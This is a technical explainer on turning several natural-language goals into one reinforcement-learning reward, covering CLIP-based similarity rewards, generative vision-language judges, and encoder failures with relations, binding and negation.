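# Combining several natural-language goals into a single reward for reinforcement learning

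## Agents, rewards and goals written in words

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number, and traditionally a programmer writes the formula that computes it. In a line of research that began around 2018, a person instead states the goal in words, and a trained model scores how well a scene matches the statement. People usually have several goals at once, but the agent still learns from one number per step. The goals must therefore be combined into a single number, and how they are combined determines which ones the agent fulfills.

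### States, actions and return

Suppose a robot arm works in a kitchen where a mug is on the table and a drawer is open. The designer has two goals, "the mug is on the shelf" and "the drawer is closed", and a model scores each goal from 0 (not met at all) to 1 (fully met). We write $m$ for the mug's score and $d$ for the drawer's.

At each time step, the arm is in a state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the angles of its joints, the position of the mug and how far the drawer sticks out. In practice, the arm may have only a camera image. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, notes that writers often simplify by assuming that the observation reveals the whole state. The agent picks an action, such as a small movement of the gripper, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. Nobody tells the agent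 which action would have been best. Its rule for choosing actions is called the policy, and learning means changing the policy to get more reward.

"More reward" means more over the whole course of events, since a movement that earns nothing now may be the one that gets the mug to the shelf later. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, give the usual definition of the return from step $t$:

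$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 delayed by two steps counts for 0.81. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. Many algorithms estimate these values and then choose actions that lead to high-value states.

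### Why everything wanted has to fit into one number

Suppose one policy leaves the mug on the shelf and the drawer open, scoring $m = 0.9$ and $d = 0.1$, while another half-finishes both jobs, scoring $m = 0.5$ and $d = 0.5$. Neither policy scores higher on both goals. An algorithm that searches for the best policy needs a way to rank them, and combining each pair of scores into a single number provides one. This also sets how much progress on the drawer is worth a given amount of progress on the mug, whether or not the designer considered that trade-off.

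The reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single scalar signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis formally in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, and Abel and Ho (2026) review the results of this line of work in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. Abel and Ho point out that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the ordering of policies that the rewards produce. Two utility functions that differ only in scale and zero point express the same preferences.

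Bowling and colleagues proved in 2023 that a reward function can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory and a fifth axiom about time. One of the four, completeness, requires that any two outcomes be comparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang denies that all experiences are comparable, and a designer who has no view on how far putting a mug on the shelf makes up for leaving a drawer open is in the position she describes. Training can still go ahead, but the formula that combines the goals then supplies a preference the designer never had. Other formalisms keep the goals separate, for instance by treating one as a constraint or by ranking them in strict order of priority.

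Most algorithms also require the reward to be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action (in some definitions also on the next state) and not on the history before them. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. In one of their examples, there are two states and two actions, and the designer wants the agent to act differently in the two states; either assignment of actions is acceptable. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so taking the same action in both states is also optimal, which the designer wanted to rule out. Another example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If the state is just the agent's position, it doesn't include the previous move, so a Markov reward cannot depend on whether the agent has turned.

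In the kitchen, too, a designer may want the drawer shut only after the mug has reached the shelf, but a picture of the finished kitchen doesn't show which happened first. The standard remedy is to add a small memory of what has already happened to the state, as a reward machine does.

### The first rewards learned from language

An agent that follows written instructions needs a way to detect when it has carried one out. For a long time, this meant a hand-written interpreter for the whole instruction language. Some researchers tried instead to learn the link between instructions and rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) traces these attempts back to work from 2015 that inferred rewards from expert demonstrations paired with text.

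Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a state satisfies an instruction, given the instruction and an image of the state. The agent receives a reward of 1 when that probability exceeds 0.5, and otherwise 0. The positive training examples were a fixed set of instructions paired with states that satisfied them, and the negative examples were states the agent visited. As the agent improves, more of the states it visits are real successes, and the classifier learns to reject them. To counter this, the researchers ranked the agent's states by the classifier's output and discarded the top-ranked ones before training. Discarding the top three quarters of the states gave the best results.

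Bahdanau and colleagues tested their method in a small grid world with coloured blocks and 990 possible instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. Agents trained on the learned reward succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, against 99.9% for the strongest agents trained on the true reward. The classifier that supplied the learned reward was far less reliable early in training. During the first 20 million steps, its rate of false positives (rewards for goals that the agent had not met) was between 20 and 50%. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that these false positives helped, because they gave the agent something to learn from early on. On a looser task, building shapes out of blocks, human judges accepted 92% of the results with four blocks on the grid and 24% with eight. Most of the instructions were written in a formal language, not English, although a version that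 read them as a plain string of tokens did nearly as well on the first task (97.5%).

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used real English for a humbler purpose. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge an agent may wander for a very long time before it reaches a goal and earns its first point. The researchers had crowd workers describe three-second clips of human play and trained a network on the descriptions to judge whether a record of actions fits a sentence such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". The network sees only how often the agent has used each action so far, and no pixels. From its output they built a quantity $\phi$, the probability that actions and sentence are related minus the probability that they are not, and at each step they added to the game's own reward the term

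$$R_{\text{lang}} = \gamma\,\phi_t - \phi_{t-1}.$$

A bonus of this form can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. In the discounted sum over an episode, each $\phi$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving only the starting value and a last term that fades with time. That remainder is the same for every policy. Abel and Ho give an example of what goes wrong with a bonus that lacks this form. If a runner's only intermediate goal is to beat yesterday's time, the best plan is to get slower and then improve, over and over.

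Across 15 tasks, agents with the language bonus completed an average of 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps, compared with 903 for agents without it. The paper reports this as a 60% improvement, but the two figures give 69%. Learning was significantly faster on 11 of the tasks and significantly slower on one. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses the same idea with newer models.

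Goyal and colleagues added two rewards together, with a weight on the language reward. Their choice of weight doesn't change which policy is best, because the language reward cancels out when policies are compared. In the kitchen example, the mug and the drawer are both goals in their own right, so neither reward cancels out, and a different weight can make a different policy the best one.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

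Both early systems needed training data from the game or grid in which the agent would act. Models pretrained on images and text from the internet removed much of that need. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining, 2021). These models have an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so one can compare a picture with a sentence directly.

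The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the sentence "the mug is on the shelf" has the embedding (3, 4), a photograph of a mug on a shelf has (4, 3), and a photograph of a mug on the floor has (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5.

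| Photograph | Sum of products with (3, 4) | Divided by 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on the shelf, (4, 3) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 0.96 |
| Mug on the floor, (5, 0) | 15 + 0 = 15 | 0.60 |

The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It runs from −1 to 1, and doubling every entry of an embedding leaves it unchanged.

Contrastive training is what makes matching pairs point the same way. The model receives a batch of $N$ images with their captions and computes the similarity $c_{jk}$ of every image $j$ with every caption $k$. For caption $k$ the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

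$$L_k = -\log \frac{\exp(c_{kk}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(c_{jk}/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, controls how sharply the formula separates near from far. A mirror-image loss has the model pick the right caption for each image. With just the two photographs above and $\tau = 0.1$, the fraction comes to about 0.973 and the loss to 0.027; had both photographs been equally similar to the sentence, the loss would have been 0.693.

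Adding the same amount to every cosine similarity in the batch does not change the loss. Training therefore teaches the model which picture fits a caption best, but a cosine of 0.96 need not mean that a task is 96% done.

This becomes a reward when the system embeds the goal sentence once, embeds the camera image at every step, and gives the agent the cosine between them. The reward then depends only on the current image. Some models score a short run of video instead, so the reward is no longer Markov in the current image. MineCLIP, a model for the game Minecraft that Klissarov and colleagues describe, scores the last 16 frames together. Such scores may not be reliable on physical tasks. *RoboReward* (2026) tests vision-language models as judges of robot behaviour and finds that they do far worse at this than on images or text. Language models can also write the reward function as program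 code, so that no model compares a scene with a sentence. Perez, Proux and colleagues (2023) had one do this for a simulated robot arm in *LARG2, Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation*.

### Where several goals can meet

Once the designer of the kitchen robot has a scoring model, they can combine the two goals before scoring, after scoring, or over the course of an episode.

The designer can combine the goals before scoring by writing them as one sentence, such as "the mug is on the shelf and the drawer is closed". The text encoder turns this composite prompt into a single embedding, so scoring produces a single cosine similarity. This needs no extra machinery, but the encoder determines the relative weight of the two goals, and the designer can neither set nor read that weight.

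The designer scores each sentence separately, then combines $m$ and $d$ with a formula. The average is 0.5 for both kitchens above, so training an agent on it favors neither. The minimum is 0.1 for the kitchen with the open drawer and 0.5 for the half-finished one.

Combination over time concerns whether the goals have to hold at the same moment, each at some moment, or in a certain order. Some of it happens even if the designer doesn't plan it, because the return adds up rewards from different steps. Suppose the reward is the average of $m$ and $d$, there is no discounting, and an episode lasts 100 steps. An arm that keeps the mug on the shelf with the drawer open for 50 steps, then takes the mug down and shuts the drawer for the other 50, collects 50 points. An arm that meets neither goal for 50 steps and both for the remaining 50 also collects 50 points, although only this second arm ever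 meets both goals at once, as the designer wanted.

A designer can also keep the rewards separate, let the agent learn the value of states and actions separately for each goal, and combine those values when the agent has to act. The agent can then reuse what it has learned about each goal, but Abel and Ho give a reason to be careful with any method that merges finished behaviour. Suppose a rat knows the best route to a large cheese by way of a small blue one, and the best route to the same large cheese by way of a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. A rat that set out to reach all three would have planned a path through them.

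## Scoring how well a scene matches one description

The simplest score for a single goal is the cosine similarity from an unmodified pretrained model such as CLIP. Its accuracy depends on how well the model can tell success from failure in scenes that may look nothing like its training images. Some researchers have changed the formula to fix particular faults, and others have replaced it with a generative model that answers questions about the scene.

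### From image to reward

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the plain method on simulated tasks. At each step the simulator renders the state $s$ as an image $\psi(s)$. With $\text{CLIP}_I$ for the image encoder, $\text{CLIP}_L$ for the text encoder and $l$ for the goal sentence, the reward is

$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s) = \frac{\text{CLIP}_L(l)\cdot \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))}{\lVert \text{CLIP}_L(l)\rVert \,\lVert \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))\rVert}$$

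The learning algorithm stays the same. It stores past steps in a buffer, and at regular intervals CLIP scores a batch of the stored images.

The researchers began with two standard test problems. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the score peaked with the pole upright. In MountainCar, where a car has to reach the top of a hill, the score peaked in roughly the right place but was so uneven along the way that they could not train an agent on it. Once they drew the car and hill with realistic textures, agents solved the task. They suspect that CLIP scores a scene more accurately when it looks more like CLIP's training images.

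Rocamonde and colleagues' main experiment used a humanoid robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo and eight poses, each described in a single sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The robot learned five of them (kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits) with 100% success. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers think standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish these poses from it.

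An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time steps. One of the researchers rated all 100 episodes for each task. The episodes came from the training checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward across four runs, so the figures describe the best run by that measure, not a typical one.

Two further tests showed that success on the kneeling task depended heavily on how the scene was rendered and which CLIP model scored it. With the simulator's original colours, the success rate was 36%. More realistic textures raised it to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. Of four CLIP models of different sizes, the three smaller ones produced no successes, while the largest publicly available model produced 100%, over two runs. Agreement between the scores and human labels, measured by EPIC distance, improved steadily with model size, so it did not predict where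 the jump in success would occur.

### Removing what the sentence doesn't describe

An image embedding reflects the lighting, the background and the camera angle as well as the pose or object that matters. All of these affect the cosine. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to remove them with a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal: "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The reward becomes

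$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \bigr\rVert^2 .$$

When $\alpha = 0$, the score is the plain cosine similarity, and when $\alpha = 1$, it depends only on the image's position along the line from baseline to goal.

Suppose the description "a mug on a shelf" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the baseline "a mug" has (1, 0, 0). The third entry reflects how dark the room is. A photograph of the mug on the shelf at night has the embedding (0.36, 0.48, 0.8), and one of the mug on the floor in daylight has (0.96, 0.28, 0).

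| Photograph | Reward with α = 0 | Reward with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| On the shelf, dark room | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| On the floor, daylight | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The plain cosine is higher for the mug on the floor, because darkness moves the other embedding further from the sentence's. The projection removes the third entry, which reverses the order. The projection can also remove something that matters, so the researchers tuned $\alpha$, and most values between 0 and 1 worked better than either extreme. On the kneeling task, the projection brought the scores closer to human labels, especially for the smaller models. The humanoid success rates above come from the plain cosine.

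Another approach is to subtract a reference from the image as well as from the text. Cui and colleagues proposed such a method, ZeST, in 2022, and Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, used this version of it:

$$r_i = \bigl(F(s_i) - F(s_0)\bigr)\cdot\bigl(L(x) - L(x_0)\bigr)$$

Here $F$ and $L$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $s_0$ is the first image of the episode, $x$ is the instruction and $x_0$ is its opposite, such as "close microwave" for "open microwave". Whatever stays the same during the episode largely cancels, so the reward measures whether the scene has changed in the direction the words describe. This is a problem for goals that already hold at the start. If the kitchen drawer is closed in the first image and the scene doesn't change, the goal of keeping it closed earns exactly 0, as any other goal would.

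Adeniji and colleagues plotted the scores from this method and two video-based ones over expert demonstrations of robot tasks. The scores were very noisy and didn't rise smoothly as the expert made progress. They therefore used language scores only to pretrain agents, with a reward that was a weighted sum of a novelty bonus (weight 0.9) and the language score (weight 0.1). They then trained the agents further on a hand-written reward. Their main system, LAMP, took its language score from R3M, a model trained to judge whether a sentence explains the change between two video frames. Agents pretrained this way consistently learned faster than those that started from scratch, and at least about as fast as those pretrained on novelty alone.

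It is less clear how much the meaning of the sentences contributed. In one test, the researchers replaced the instructions with snippets of Shakespeare. Without the novelty bonus, agents pretrained on these snippets later learned to pick up a cup about as well as agents pretrained on sensible instructions, but they did much worse when the bonus was used.

### Comparing one description with others

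A cosine ranks descriptions but doesn't come with a threshold for success. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, built a threshold out of the ranking. They compared the image $o$ with the goal $l$ and with a list of other descriptions $l'$, and converted the cosines $c$ into probabilities:

$$p(o,l) = \frac{\exp\bigl(c(o,l)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{l'}\exp\bigl(c(o,l')/\tau\bigr)}$$

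The sum in the denominator includes the goal itself. If $p$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise, the reward is 0. Suppose the goal has a cosine of 0.30, two other descriptions have 0.26 and 0.25, and $\tau$ is 0.01. Then $p$ is about 0.98. If a dim room lowers all three cosines by 0.05, $p$ stays the same.

The choice of the other descriptions now matters, because the probabilities on the list add up to 1. If a designer puts "the mug is on the shelf" and "the drawer is closed" on the same list, they cannot both score above 0.5, even in a kitchen where both are true. Goals that should be true at the same time therefore each need their own list. A single list suits goals that exclude each other, such as having a particular app open on a phone.

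One of the two test domains was opening apps on an emulated Android phone, first with 10 apps and then with 60. The other was Playhouse, a simulated home where the agent had to find, lift or move objects. Agents trained only on the CLIP reward also improved on the true reward, though a gap between the two remained. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true one falls, but they note that this holds only within their training budget. Across models from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, larger ones gave more accurate rewards and better agents.

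The wording of the goal also made a large difference. "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because internet captions describe what a picture shows and rarely contain instructions.

### Scoring a whole episode

A single image of a closed drawer doesn't show whether the robot closed it. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, scored the video of the entire episode with S3D, a model trained on instructional clips of people doing everyday activities. They thinned each episode of 128 frames to 32 and embedded the result as $\mathbf{z}^v$. The agent earns nothing until the last step, $T$, when its reward is the product of this embedding and the embedding $\mathbf{z}^d$ of the description:

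$$r_T = \mathbf{z}^v\cdot\mathbf{z}^d$$

It therefore has to work out for itself which actions helped.

Simulated robot arms learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button using a language reward based on phrases such as "robot closing green drawer", before they had received any true reward. They earned more than twice as much true reward as agents trained with two imitation-learning methods, which each had one demonstration and access to the simulator's exact state. The language reward did not produce full solutions on two harder tasks, pushing a coffee mug and opening a faucet. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best checkpoint of each run, which a designer with only a description could not do.

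When Sontakke and colleagues used CLIP to score only the final frame, the agents got no useful signal. The researchers attributed this to the lack of motion information. But CLIP and S3D were also trained on different data, so the test does not isolate the effect of video.

Since this score is the dot product of two vectors, adding the scores for two descriptions is the same as scoring the episode against the sum of their embeddings. When Sontakke and colleagues used several demonstration videos instead of a description, their agents did worse than with one video. The researchers suspect that a blend of embeddings may not correspond to any successful episode.

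### Comparing text with text

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, avoided comparing images with text altogether. In their system, ELLM, a captioner describes in words what the agent has just done, and a language encoder $E$ embeds both the caption and the goal. The score is

$$\Delta = \cos\bigl(E(\text{caption}), E(\text{goal})\bigr),$$

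and the agent receives $\Delta$ if it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise nothing. A caption can include the action as well as its result, and the method doesn't depend on whether the game looks like a photograph.

The goals came from a language model, which suggested several at each step based on a description of the situation. The agent received the score of the best-matching suggestion, and each goal was rewarded only once per episode. Taking the maximum makes sense for exploration, where any of the suggestions is good enough, but a kitchen robot with this reward could get the full reward for the mug while ignoring the drawer.

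In Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, ELLM agents unlocked about 6 achievements per episode. Agents with an exact, hand-coded reward for sensible goals unlocked 9, and agents that sought only novelty unlocked fewer than 3. The captions in these runs came from the simulator and were always correct. Later runs used a captioner trained on 847 human and 900 synthetic labels. It rarely missed a real achievement, but its captions often resembled goals the agent hadn't met, so the agent received many false positive rewards. Performance dropped but remained fairly good, which fits what Bahdanau and colleagues had seen in their grid world.

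### Paying for progress

An agent that earns the cosine at every step also earns something for standing still in a scene that half matches the description. Paying for changes in the score avoids this. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, define a potential from CLIP's image encoder $f_I$ and text encoder $f_T$:

$$\Phi(s) = \alpha\,\cos\bigl(f_I(s), f_T(l)\bigr) - (1-\alpha)\,\cos\bigl(f_I(s), f_I(s_0)\bigr)$$

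With $\alpha = 0.7$, the first term rises as the scene approaches the description, and the second penalises resemblance to the first image. For a drawer that should stay closed, this penalty is worse than ZeST's zero because it favours any visible change.

If the agent received only the discounted change in $\Phi$, the bonus would leave the best policy unchanged, like the language bonus of Goyal and colleagues. It would then also need a second reward to work with, since a term that cancels for every policy cannot teach a goal by itself. The reward in Reward-Zero goes further:

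$$R = r_{\text{base}} + \beta\,\sigma(\Phi)\,(1+\Delta\Phi)$$

$r_{\text{base}}$ is either $\Phi$ or its change since the last step, $\Delta\Phi$ is any increase in $\Phi$ since the last step, and $\sigma$ is a smooth switch that turns on near the goal. The agent collects the added bonus at every step it spends near the goal, so the guarantee no longer applies. In the robot experiments, Zhang and colleagues added their reward to a hand-written one, and the agents learned faster and succeeded more often than with the hand-written reward alone.

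They also checked whether the potential rises as a task progresses. Their benchmark has 24 images, four from each of six successful episodes of five simulated tasks. That gives 18 steps from one image to the next. CLIP's score rose on 13 of them (72%). The competing method had a generative model with 3 billion parameters describe each image, then compared the description with the goal text. The scores from its best versions rose on 12 steps (67%). A one-step difference is far too small to rank the methods. CLIP was clearly faster, though, taking about 5 milliseconds per image while the captioning method took about 2 seconds, or 400 times as long.

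Neither method tracked progress well. Each produced a steadily rising score in at most two of the six episodes. In the peg-insertion task, the peg was about seven pixels long in the image that CLIP received. The captioning model sometimes described a peg lying on the table as partly inserted. One prompt allowed it to reply "No actions completed" when unsure, and it gave that reply for every image.

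### Later tests of similarity

Many researchers have fine-tuned contrastive models on robot data, using increasingly complicated training objectives. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, compared several of these objectives using the same underlying model, data and test tasks. A simple triplet loss, which trains the model to place a matching pair closer together than a mismatched one, outperformed the more complicated methods. They suggest that much of the reported progress came from better data and architectures.

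Researchers also disagree about how well the pretrained models match scenes with descriptions. One way to test this is to score every scene against every description and arrange the scores in a grid, with the matching pairs on the diagonal. *MARVL* (2026) reports a weak diagonal and noisy scores elsewhere, while Sontakke and colleagues found a strong diagonal for S3D on videos of simulated robot tasks. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* describes similarity rewards in general as very noisy and often poorly aligned with what the designer wants, but it bases this on papers from 2022 and 2023.

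### Asking a model whether the goal is met

A generative vision-language model takes images and a written question and replies in text. The designer of the kitchen robot can ask, "Is the mug on the shelf?" and turn the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. The designer can also use the probability the model assigns to "yes", ask for a score from 1 to 5, or show the model two images and ask which is closer to the goal.

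A model that answers only yes or no can accept too many failures. *VLAW* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-VL, a model with 4 billion parameters, judged 40 robot episodes that people had labelled. It accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the episodes it accepted were failures. Accepting an episode only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 substantially reduced false positives.

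*RoboReward* reports a much larger test, in which 22 models marked 2,831 videos of real robots from 1 (no progress) to 5 (all requirements met). Compared with marks that people had checked, GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 on average, GPT-5 by 0.81, Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85 and the weakest model by 1.61. If all five marks were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2. Accuracy also varied widely with the robot and setting. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one group of videos and 1.37 on another. The general-purpose models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

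The researchers then trained their own 8-billion-parameter model, which reached an error of 0.67. Most existing robot videos show successes, so they created examples of failure by pairing a video with an instruction the robot had not carried out, or by cutting the video short. Without these examples, a smaller version's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with rewards from a person, their own model, or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model. The table shows the success rates over 20 trials.

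| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini's average error on the videos was 0.91, only about a quarter of a mark more than RoboReward's, but Gemini was nearly useless for the first task. In simulation, too, more accurate reward models produced better agents, with a correlation of 0.83. Learned marks for progress worked almost as well there as the true reward, but learned yes-or-no judgements worked much worse.

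Unlike these tests, *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares a generative judge with similarity scores. It trains a reward model on a generative model's ratings, and the resulting agents did better than those trained with any of the alternatives, including similarity scores, on 6 of 7 simulated tasks. This result is stronger evidence than the 18 steps in Reward-Zero's benchmark because it measures what agents learned. Reward-Zero also tested a captioner, which had to describe the scene without being asked to judge it.

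Generative models take longer to score a scene, and the total extra time depends on how many scores the designer requests. At the speeds that Zhang and colleagues measured, scoring a million images one after another would take CLIP about 83 minutes and the captioning method about 23 days. The real robot in RoboReward trained for 6,000 steps in episodes of up to 70 steps, with one score per episode, so it may have needed fewer than a hundred scores per task.

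Another reason to query generative models infrequently is that their scores are neither smooth nor calibrated from one robot state to the next, according to *Beyond Pixels* (2026). This makes the scores better suited to coarse judgements than to a reward at every step. A common compromise is to collect a limited number of judgements and train a small, fast reward model on them. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* trains this model on preferences between states, then uses it as a potential on top of the task's own reward, which makes wrong labels less harmful.

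## Putting all the goals into one sentence

With a composite prompt, such as "the mug is on the shelf and the drawer is closed", the text encoder has to combine the goals. Tests since 2022 suggest that encoders often do this badly. CLIP and similar models capture which things a sentence mentions much better than how the sentence connects them.

### What one embedding has to hold

For the cosine to be high only when both goals hold, the embedding of the kitchen sentence has to record the objects, which of them is closed, which is on which, and that "and" requires both halves. For a goal such as "no mug is on the floor", the embedding also has to record the negation.

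Researchers say an encoder behaves like a bag of words if its output depends on which words a sentence contains but not on how they connect. Such an encoder gives the same embedding to "the red mug is on the shelf and the blue mug is on the table" and to the same sentence with the colours swapped, so an agent earns the same reward for either arrangement. Matching each attribute to the right object is called binding.

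The word "and" causes trouble of its own. Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be the embeddings of the two goal sentences and $\mathbf{s}$ that of the image, all of length 1, so that the separate scores are $m = \mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{a}$ and $d = \mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{b}$. If the encoder represents the composite prompt as the sum of its halves, scaled back to length 1, the reward is

$$\mathbf{s}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}\rVert} = \frac{m+d}{\lVert\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}\rVert}.$$

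Although the designer joined the goals with "and", the reward is proportional to the average of $m$ and $d$. If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are at right angles, the denominator is $\sqrt{2}$, and a kitchen with $m = 0.9$ and $d = 0.1$ earns 0.71, the same as one with 0.5 for each.

Real encoders don't simply add up the halves of a sentence, but there is still no sentence embedding that makes the reward equal the smaller of $m$ and $d$ for every possible image embedding. This is because the cosine with a fixed sentence is a linear function of the image embedding, while the minimum of the two scores is nonlinear. The image encoder could still make the conjunction work if it learned in training to encode a common feature in images that meet both goals, but not in images that meet only one.

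### Tests of relations and word order

*ReCLIP* (Subramanian, Merrill et al., 2022) tested six CLIP models on computer-generated pictures of coloured spheres, cubes and cylinders. In each trial, CLIP scored a picture against two phrases, such as "a blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder" and the same phrase with "right" instead of "left". In the control task, both phrases listed objects, and one included an object that wasn't in the picture. *ReCLIP* also ran both tasks with one phrase and two pictures.

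| Task | Relation reversed | One object wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One picture, two phrases (295 trials) | 43–53% correct | 90–96% correct |
| One phrase, two pictures (227 trials) | 49–52% correct | 94–97% correct |

Random guessing would score 50% on this test. CLIP recognised the objects well, but their arrangement had almost no effect on its choices. This matters for single goals too, since "the mug is on the shelf" contains a relation. However, the test covered only left, right, in front and behind, not "on".

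*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) provides another set of tests. Some swap the attributes of two objects or the two sides of a relation. In others, the model has to pick the original caption from among versions with the words rearranged. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, reports that strong models score near chance on this benchmark. Lo also points out that the rearranged captions are ungrammatical, so a program can spot the original without looking at the picture. A later benchmark, SugarCrepe, was built to remove such giveaways, and models do worst on swaps there too.

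Each encoder may hold more information than these tests reveal. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds that CLIP loses track of which attribute belongs to which object when it compares an image with a text, but not within images or within texts. This is little help to a reward designer, since a similarity reward always compares an image with a text.

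### Negation

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search for "a plain blue shirt with no logos", where CLIP typically ignores the "no". In a reward, the same fault can reverse a goal. If the goal is that no mug should be on the floor, the agent may get a higher reward when one is there, because the image then matches more of the words.

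*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced the NegBench benchmark. CLIP models scored close to chance on its multiple-choice questions with negated captions. In its image search test, adding negated statements to the captions reduced the share of searches with the right image in the top five results by 6.8 to 7.7% for three CLIP models.

The small drop in the search test is only weak evidence that models handle negation. If a caption describes a beach with a dog and no people, a model can often find the photograph from the beach and the dog alone. Sammani and colleagues argue that search-based measures can't reliably show whether a model has taken negation into account, and they propose using a generative model as the judge instead.

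One cause is that at most 0.7% of the captions used for pretraining contain a negation, according to *Not Just What's There* (2026). Negation is also hard to represent geometrically. Images of dogs occupy a compact region of the embedding space, so one point can stand for "dog", but images without a dog can show anything else. *SpaceVLM* (2025) therefore represents a negated description as a region instead of a single point.

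### Whether one vector could ever be enough

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that better training cannot solve the problem. They claim to prove that no embedding space scored by cosine similarity can represent basic image content correctly and also handle attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. Early in the proof, they place the embedding of a two-object image at the scaled sum of the embeddings for each object alone, much like the sum of two goals above.

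This step assumes more than Kang and colleagues' stated condition requires. The condition is only that an image of a mug and a drawer scores higher with "mug" than with something absent. They look for the position that maximises the scores of the objects present minus those of the absent ones, but other positions also meet the condition, and these need not be sums.

Lo restated the conditions for scenes of objects with attributes and showed that a set of vectors can satisfy all of them at once. For scenes of $k$ objects, $2k$ dimensions are enough, far fewer than the 512 that Lo takes as typical of CLIP. In principle, then, a single vector can bind attributes to objects. The result doesn't cover spatial relations or negation, so Kang and colleagues' claim about those remains open.

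Lo's explanation for why trained encoders nevertheless fail starts with the contrastive loss. The wrong captions in a training batch almost never contain the same words as the right one in a different pairing, so a model that ignores pairing rarely pays for it. Lo analyses a simplified loss with one wrong caption at a time. If $\pi$ is the probability that the wrong caption has the same words as the right one, paired differently or not, then

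$$L_{\text{ignoring pairing}} - L_{\text{binding}} \le \pi\log 2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is very small as long as the model easily rejects captions with different words. If one wrong caption in a thousand has the same words, the model can reduce its loss by no more than about 0.0007 by learning to bind. Guessing between two captions costs 0.69.

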